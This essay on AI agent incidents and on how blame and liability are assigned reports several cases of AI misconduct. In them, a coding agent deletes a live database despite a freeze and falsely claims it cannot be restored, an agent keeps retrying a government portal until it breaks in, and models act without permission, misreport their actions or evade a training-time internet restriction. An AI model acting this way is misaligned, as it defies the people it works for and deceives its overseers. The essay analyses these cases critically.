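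One of the Austin incidents had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with its lights flashing and stop arms out. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), federal accident investigators found that the car's software sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus.

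The worst mistake here was the assistant's, because the car stopped and asked, as we would want an unsure learner to do. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. We don't know how often human drivers in Austin do this, so we can't tell whether Waymo's cars do it more or less often. But the whole fleet shares a software fault, so one successful update could correct thousands of cars at once.

A crash in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January raises the question of how well driverless cars anticipate danger. A child on her way to school ran into the road from behind a stopped vehicle, and a Waymo car hit her, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before hitting her, and that in its model a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14.

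That comparison begins when the child appears, when the car's speed is already set. When a car brakes steadily, the square of its speed falls by the same amount over a given distance, whatever its starting speed. Here the square fell by at least 17² − 6² = 253, so a car that started below √253, or about 16 miles an hour, would have stopped in the same distance. Driving one mile an hour slower might therefore have prevented the collision, although the child's position would also have been slightly different.

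This doesn't show that 17 miles an hour was careless. But Blad reports that other children and a crossing guard were nearby, and a careful driver who notices them may slow down before having to brake. Mobileye's rule about taking care where visibility is limited covers part of this. NHTSA is examining both how this car reacted and how the cars are meant to behave near schools at the start and end of the day.

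### A deleted database

AI agents can also cause harm outside driving. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an American software investor, was building a business application with an agent from Replit, a company whose tools let people create software by describing what they want. Lemkin said publicly that he had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without permission. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

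A conscientious employee would have understood that a freeze applies even when something looks broken, and perhaps especially then, because people make bad repairs in a hurry. She would have left the database alone and called Lemkin. If she had already deleted it, she would have told him at once and helped him look for a backup. The agent told him the data could not be restored, but he tried anyway and recovered it.

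The agent also wrote that it had "panicked" and described the deletion as a catastrophic failure. A language model can produce such words, which read like someone taking responsibility, without anything resembling panic having occurred. The false statement about recovery matters more because Lemkin might have believed it and given up.

In practice, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, answered for the deletion. He apologised publicly, called it unacceptable and announced changes that included separating test databases from live ones. That separation was an ordinary precaution the company could have taken earlier, so it is hard to argue that nobody could have prevented the harm.

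People delete live databases too. In 2017 an engineer at the software company GitLab did so after confusing two servers while trying to fix a fault, and the company lost about six hours of users' data. In Lemkin's case, the prohibition covered any change, so following it would have protected the database even if the agent had misunderstood the database's state.

### A blocked request for health statistics

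In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending in Australia gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes this as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

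Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that a government site had repeatedly refused access to an OpenAI agent, which kept trying and found a way round, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian account of a Reuters report. The defence minister, Richard Marles, said the portal held only aggregate statistics about medical services, not personal data.

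A human researcher might reasonably have tried the portal, since governments publish a lot of health statistics. She might have tried again in case the site was faulty. After several refusals, she would have asked the department for the files or reported that they were unavailable. She would also have known that the research request was not urgent enough to justify bypassing a government's restrictions.

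OpenAI acknowledged that its models "took actions we did not intend". Albanese complained that the company had not notified his government until 10 September, at least ten weeks after the event. He said Australia's investigation would also examine why its own systems had not detected the intrusion. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts show delays and worries in Canberra.

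The people responsible for the delay failed to act responsibly, whatever we conclude about the agent. The nurse who gave a wrong dose reported it while there was still time to help the patient. OpenAI's statement accepts that the company was responsible for explaining the agent's actions, but an explanation after ten weeks is much less useful to whoever has to secure the portal.

### A model kept from release

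On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing demanding tasks without human help. But in internal tests it sometimes went ahead without asking the user's permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, or gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

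An employee asked to complete a project knows that the request covers the usual steps but not everything that might help. For example, someone asked to organise a conference may book a room, but would check before signing a contract for a hotel. Most employers never write these limits down. When an employee isn't sure what the request covers, asking usually takes a few minutes.

OpenAI took responsibility for this model before customers could use it, which is better than doing so after a deletion, although the company was judging its own product by its own standard. Nobody outside the company was hurt, so the case would probably not appear in a list of accidents. It may still be better evidence than an accident, because a company that tests a model many times can compare it with its predecessor on the same tasks.

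OpenAI had been having trouble with its controls for some time. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on 20 September a different model got round a restriction on internet access during training. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for roughly another two and a half hours.

### What a list of cases leaves out

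We can't estimate from these cases how often agents go wrong. News outlets don't report it when an agent leaves a frozen database alone. Many failures also go unreported, because the owner recovers the data quietly or never discovers the intrusion. The reported cases could therefore make agents look more or less dangerous than they are.

Even a complete count of incidents would be misleading without a measure of use. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that autonomous vehicles in the United States had 9.4 incidents involving injury or damage per million miles in 2024 and 5.4 in 2025. Over the same period, the miles they drove grew about 3.3 times, though the 2025 mileage is partly an extrapolation. The number of incidents therefore nearly doubled while the vehicles became safer per mile.

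For agents, there is no obvious equivalent of miles. A company could count tasks, hours of work, or occasions when an agent had the power to delete something, and the choice would change the result. If an agent makes one unauthorised deletion in 100,000 tasks, but only 500 of those tasks gave it access to live data, its rate is one in 100,000 across all tasks and one in 500 across tasks with access. The second rate is the one that matters to someone about to give it access.

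A fair comparison would also need the rate of such mistakes among employees with the same access and instructions. Employers have reasons to keep these mistakes private, and they deal with many of them informally. Driverless cars can be compared with people using better data, because a federal order requires crash reports and police have kept records on human drivers for decades. But IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that companies don't have to publish their mileage, and that Waymo does so voluntarily. Its competitors' crash counts are public, but their crash rates can't be calculated.

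Controlled tests can measure a failure rate, though only on artificial tasks. Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations. Because the attacks were simulated, the result is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use, but it does show that a more capable model can be worse at staying within its authority.

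### Not seeing a limit, or not keeping to it

The Dreyfus brothers would expect machines to fail in situations that rules don't cover. The Waymo car in Atlanta fits that expectation, because it failed to recognise an ordinary situation when the usual sign was out of view. Lemkin's agent does not, because his instruction was explicit and the agent only had to do nothing to follow it.

Following a clear instruction can still take judgement. An agent may treat a freeze as covering the features it is building but not an apparent fault in the database. Or an instruction given early in a long task may influence the agent less and less. In either case the agent could repeat the instruction perfectly when asked, so its later admission that it broke the freeze doesn't show that the freeze affected its decision.

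The Medicare case is ambiguous in another way. Most of the obstacles that software constantly runs into are faults that a good agent should work around, such as a broken link or a file in an unexpected format, but a few are prohibitions. People usually tell the two apart easily, partly because they think about who put the obstacle there and why. An agent that can't do this will treat a refusal as another technical problem.

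Imagine an agent that meets 100 obstacles, of which 90 are faults and 10 are prohibitions. If it can't tell them apart and persists 60 per cent of the time, it will try to get past 54 faults and 6 prohibitions. If users complain that it gives up too easily, its developers might train it to persist 90 per cent of the time. It will then try to get past 81 faults, but also 9 prohibitions. Whatever the rate, the agent can't both persist against faults and respect prohibitions unless it learns to tell them apart.

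OpenAI described a trade-off in GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had improved on what the company calls laziness, a tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult, but had got worse at staying within its authority. We would expect this if the model was poor at recognising prohibitions, but also if it recognised them well and its training had given more weight to finishing the task.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by varying the reason an agent is given for the same obstacle. One message would say that the server was temporarily faulty, and another that the owner did not permit access. An agent that persisted equally often in both cases would not be responding to the prohibition. An agent that usually stopped when the owner denied access, but continued when the task carried a large reward, would recognise the limit but give it too little weight.

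Concealment would be further evidence. Agents sometimes misreport their work because they have lost track of it, but such mistakes should affect permitted and forbidden steps about equally. If an agent left out mainly the forbidden ones, something in it must distinguish them, whether or not we call that understanding. The reports that GPT-6.1 Astra misdescribed its actions are a reason to check for this pattern, but they don't establish it.

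The answer affects what developers should do. More varied examples might help a system that can't recognise a limit, much as they might help a car recognise a school bus from the side. They would do little to stop a system that recognises the limit and carries on. Its developers would have to change what training rewards, and until that worked, whoever deployed it would have to withhold any permission whose misuse they could not accept.

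## How people, institutions and courts assign responsibility

When an AI agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database, the AI company's chief executive answered for it. In experiments, though, many people blame the machine, sometimes more than the person using it. Journals and courts have so far insisted on holding a human or a company responsible.

### Blaming a machine

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, gave 513 Americans a short invented story about a farm. Jarvis, who manages the potato fields, uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. The story had twelve versions, and each participant read one. Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that makes its own decisions. Jarvis either knows about the pollution or doesn't, and either people fall seriously ill or a rainy season prevents any harm. Participants rated Jarvis's blame from 1 to 7.

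Participants' blame depended much more on what Jarvis knew than on which type of agent Jarvis was. Leaving aside variation due to the other factors, knowledge accounted for about 22 per cent of the variation in blame, and the type of agent for about 4 per cent. Participants were as willing to say that the robot "knew" about the pollution as that it "had information" about it. They seem to have applied their ordinary idea of blame to the robot without much adjustment.

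In one odd exception, participants blamed the robot less when its fertiliser made people ill than when rain prevented any harm. Stuart and Kneer suspect that when someone has been hurt, people look for a human who is really responsible, and don't want to excuse that person by blaming the robot. This is plausible, but the participants rated only Jarvis, so the experiment can't show whether they blamed a human instead.

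A related experiment, Kneer and Stuart's *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), did include the robot's user. The more sophisticated the system was, the more blame the 347 participants shifted from the user to the system. A company could exploit this by describing its product as more independent than it is.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) used a story closer to current AI agents, in which an AI system hacks bank accounts to make money. About 50 British and American participants read each version and gave the AI and the user separate blame ratings from 0 to 100.

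| Version | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| User asks for money and specifies hacking | 47 | 87 |
| User asks for money, AI decides to hack | 74 | 50 |
| AI decides to seek money and to hack | 73 | 49 |

People blamed whoever chose the crime. Whether the AI had also chosen the goal made almost no difference, which is surprising because a user who never asked for money seems to have done less than one who did. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking, people consistently judged the human to be more of a cause than an AI in the same position. When the story also included the developer, people rated the user as less of a cause, but their rating of the AI did not fall.

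People can also blame machines for their advice. In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021), participants blamed robot advisers more than human ones, and the difference was clearest when the advisers recommended doing nothing. This could be a problem for chatbots, which often recommend inaction.

### The person at the wheel

People assign blame differently when a human and a machine both make mistakes. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) describes cars in which one driver steered while another watched and could correct mistakes. If only one of them made a mistake, people put most of the blame on that driver, whether human or machine. But if one drove at a pedestrian and the other failed to step in, people blamed the human more than the machine.

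| Study | Participants | Extra points of blame for the human (out of 100) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: short description | 786 | 16.9 | 14.7–19.2 |
| 2: short description | 382 | 17.5 | 14.5–20.5 |
| 3: choice between hitting one person or five | 389 | 3.6 | 1.9–5.2 |
| 4: imitation news article | 375 | 10.7 | 6.5–15.0 |
| 5: imitation news article, representative US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 | 0.9–4.3 |

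The researchers warned that juries might be too lenient with carmakers and suggested that federal law set the standards instead. A gap of 17 points would be a good reason to worry, but the gap was less than 3 points in the most representative sample, which is weak support for their concern. Studies 4 and 5 both used imitation news articles, so the smaller gap in the last study probably has more to do with who took part than with the format.

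Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found that people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers. This is compatible with the earlier finding because the studies made different comparisons. Franklin and colleagues compared a car driving itself with a person driving a car, whereas the earlier study compared a human and a machine that had both made mistakes in the same crash. People may expect more of a machine and still blame the human more when both make mistakes.

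Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for an accident and so protect the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of the anthropologist's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel showed that a valve had received the signal to close, but not that it was stuck open, and the operators who misread the situation took much of the blame. Another is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, had to make sense of confusing readings.

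Case histories like these show that operators with little real control can be blamed, but not how often they are. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) studied the same problem in an experiment with 250 participants, who read about a car that drove itself for a long time and then suddenly told the driver to take over. The driver failed to, and the car crashed. In some versions the driver had been reading the news or looking for a podcast, and in others the driver's mind had wandered to dinner or a holiday.

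Participants recognised that distracted drivers were less able to prevent the crash, but this had no detectable effect on how responsible they considered those drivers. They rated the driver's responsibility about 65 points higher than the car's and about 56 points higher than the manufacturer's. They blamed drivers whose minds had wandered about as much as drivers who had chosen to read the news, although nobody chooses to let their mind wander, and people are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely requires them to intervene.

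The participants' ratings could be defensible, since supervising the car was the driver's job. Beckers and colleagues deliberately asked about responsibility in a broad sense that included role, cause, law and morality, so a high rating need not mean moral blame. But assigning people a job doesn't make it fair to blame them for failing at it if people generally can't do it. Criminal courts have to be especially careful about assigning blame. *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* cites the legal theorists Andreas von Hirsch and Andrew Simester, who argue that when a state condemns someone as a wrongdoer, the condemnation has to be true.

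Operators are sometimes at fault. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The company had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking for when Uber's self-driving system was in control, and had recently reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. Vasquez deserved some blame, but she had no say in Uber's decisions about braking and crew size.

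### What a blame rating means

Vignettes are good at showing what a concept depends on, because researchers can change one fact and keep everything else the same. These experiments show that people's idea of blame depends on knowledge and on who chose the harmful act, and that people will blame a machine, but they can't show that the machine deserves it. For example, every participant might blame an attentive driver for a crash that no driver could have prevented.

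It is also unclear what people mean when they blame a machine. Awad and colleagues suggest that they may have the company in mind, or may mean only that the machine caused the harm, as a forest fire may be "to blame" for driving people from their homes. In an earlier version of their paper, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), participants gave an ordinary car or its maker about 36 points out of 100 even when a human driver alone failed to avoid a pedestrian. Hardly anyone can believe that an ordinary car is morally to blame for a driver's mistake, so part of any such rating must measure something other than moral blame.

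Stuart and Kneer accept that their results don't settle whether machines are proper targets of blame. But they argue that blame is a social practice, and that if blaming machines becomes widespread, it will eventually matter morally and legally. It probably will, since jurors bring their habits into court. A widespread habit can still be unfair, as the treatment of operators shows.

### Removing the machine from the verdict

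American jurors can't assign a share of legal fault to an AI system, because it is not a legal person. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how people reassign the fault they would otherwise give the AI. They asked 199 Americans to read stories involving, for example, a faked kidnapping or lost data, and to act as jurors. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the AI, its user and the company that deployed it. They were then told that the AI could not bear fault, and divided the fault again among the other three.

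In the first round, 36 per cent of participants gave the AI some of the fault. When these participants had to reassign the AI's share, they gave part of it to the victim or the user in 27 to 73 per cent of cases, depending on how the researchers calculated the figure.

Such a shift can cost a victim a lot of money. Suppose someone loses $100,000, and a juror assigns 40 per cent of the fault to the victim, 40 per cent to the company and 20 per cent to the AI. If the juror then moves the AI's share to the company, the victim is still 40 per cent at fault and can recover $60,000. If the juror splits the AI's share equally between the victim and the company, the victim is 50 per cent at fault. The victim would then get nothing in some American states, which deny compensation to anyone who bears half the fault or more.

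Nguyen and colleagues suggest making anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care liable for the whole award, so that the victim can collect it from whichever defendant has money. That would help when blame shifts to a user who can't pay, but less when it shifts to the victim, because courts subtract the victim's share before calculating the award. Real jurors also hear lawyers' arguments and discuss the case with each other, so the size of the effect in court is uncertain.

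### Authors and airlines

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, a few papers listed it as an author, and scientific journals had to decide whether a machine could answer for its work. In January 2023 *Nature* announced that it would not accept a language model as an author, because authors are accountable for their work. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors adopted a similar rule later that year. Its criteria already required every author to agree to be accountable for the work and to ensure that questions about its accuracy were investigated and resolved.

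When a reader finds inconsistent numbers in a paper's table, the editor contacts the authors, who have to find the original data, explain the error and correct or retract the paper. If they invented the data, they may lose their jobs. A chatbot could draft the correction, but it has no job to lose and may have no record of how it produced the table. The rule against listing chatbots as authors therefore doesn't depend on how well they write. Human authors sometimes fail to answer for their work too, particularly on papers with hundreds of authors, but the journal can still question them.

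A slide from a 1979 IBM presentation stated that "a computer can never be held accountable" and must therefore never make a management decision. But the ban doesn't follow if someone else answers for the decision. The philosopher Trystan Goetze, who discusses the slide in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* on the Blog of the APA, thinks that the makers and users of a system should answer for it much as parents answer for a child. They should explain what happened, apologise and put it right, even if they could not have prevented it.

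Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility for what its chatbot told a customer. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. He did so, but the airline refused the reduction because its policy, on another page of the site, did not allow applications after travel.

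In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Rivers awarded him about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

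The decision is famous but has limited value as a precedent, because it was a small claim, it does not bind other courts, and the airline offered little support for its argument. But it shows how ordinary law can deal with a chatbot's mistake without deciding what kind of thing a chatbot is. Companies' disclaimers may not persuade the public either. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative behaviour by chatbots, some participants thought the company used such warnings to deflect blame.

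### Statutes

California has since ruled out one form of this defence. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The statute does not make defendants liable for everything their systems do. Suppose a patient sues a hospital whose AI agent deleted her record. The hospital can't defend itself by saying the agent acted on its own, but it can still argue that it could not have foreseen the error, that the error did not cause her injury, or that the developer was more at fault. If she claims negligence, she still has to show that the hospital failed to take reasonable care. A hospital that took reasonable care might therefore win, and the patient would bear the loss unless she could recover it from someone else.

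The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so a developer can be liable for a defect without having been negligent. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after its release. Developers also remain liable for defects that arise from updates under their control.

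Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But if the technology makes this proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link if the claimant has shown it to be likely. This rule is sensible for neural networks, since a patient can't be expected to explain an error that the engineers can't explain.

The directive has considerable limits:

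- It covers death, injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that people do not use for professional purposes. A patient harmed by a deleted record could claim for her injury, but Lemkin could not have claimed for his business database, or Moffatt for his fare.
- Developers may escape liability if the state of scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states can restrict this defence.
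- It does not apply to free and open-source software that its makers supply outside a commercial activity.

Contracts or other national laws will cover some of the harm that falls outside the directive, but not all of it.

### Naming someone who can answer

The argument for always holding a human or a company responsible is that the injured person needs somebody who can pay, explain what happened and change whatever caused the harm. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, add that legal accountability works only on those who respond to penalties. People value their time, money and position, so the threat of losing them affects what they do.

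Schmitz and Bryson use the term "ethics sinks" for arrangements in which responsibility disappears between people and machines. They argue that these sinks result from how institutions and their technology are designed, and are not inevitable when AI is used. They recommend that public bodies keep clear lines of human accountability and make sure that the people who use an AI system can check that it is working. If people are held accountable for a system they cannot check, they could easily become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for failures they had little control over.

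It therefore matters which human is named. The driver of a partly automated car usually can't pay compensation for a death, explain the software or change it, whereas the manufacturer can do all three. After the Medicare intrusion in Australia, only OpenAI could explain what its agent had done. A good rule would assign most of the responsibility to whoever can do these things, and hold operators responsible only for what they could reasonably have done.

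### Giving machines a legal status

The opposite proposal is to make the machine a legal person, able to own money and be sued. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would have to compensate for any damage they caused. The Commission did not adopt the idea, and in 2020 Parliament concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality.

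Supporters of such a status point out that when several companies have built different parts of an agent, it may be impractical to trace a particular decision to any of them. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, proposes extending responsibility to agents in such cases. In his view, whoever receives an instruction or a piece of advice is responsible for deciding whether to act on it. He imagines the law treating agents first as artefacts, then like children, and only later as responsible individuals. For now, though, he holds an agent's owner ultimately responsible for it.

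That concession removes much of the need for a new status. If the law makes the owner liable, the victim doesn't have to trace the decision through every component. The owner can pay the victim, then recover some of the money from suppliers.

A separate legal status could also make accidents more likely. Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $1 million of damage, and a $2,000 safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard prevents $5,000 of expected damage a year, so it is worth buying. But if the agent is a legal person with only $100,000, and its owner can't lose more than that, the safeguard saves the owner just $500, so the owner has no financial reason to buy it. Compulsory insurance could solve this problem, but the law can require owners to insure without making the agent a person.

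In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that future AI systems with goals of their own should be able to own property, make contracts and sue. Such systems would then benefit from cooperating with people and could lose those benefits by fighting them. This is a better reason for legal status than convenience in court, because it would give the machine a stake of its own. The argument depends on the machine having lasting goals that money would serve, since a fine would do little to influence a machine without them.

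Even a successful scheme of this kind would not show that the machine was morally responsible. Under maritime law, someone injured by a ship can often bring a claim against the ship itself and have a court seize and sell it to pay the damages. This is useful when the owner is in another country, but nobody thinks the ship is morally at fault. The law can also treat morally responsible people as property, as Roman law did with slaves, who understood what they were doing and could keep or break their word. A master could give a slave a fund to trade with, and the master's liability for the slave's debts was usually limited to that fund. This rule determined how much a creditor could collect, but not whether the slave had behaved honestly.
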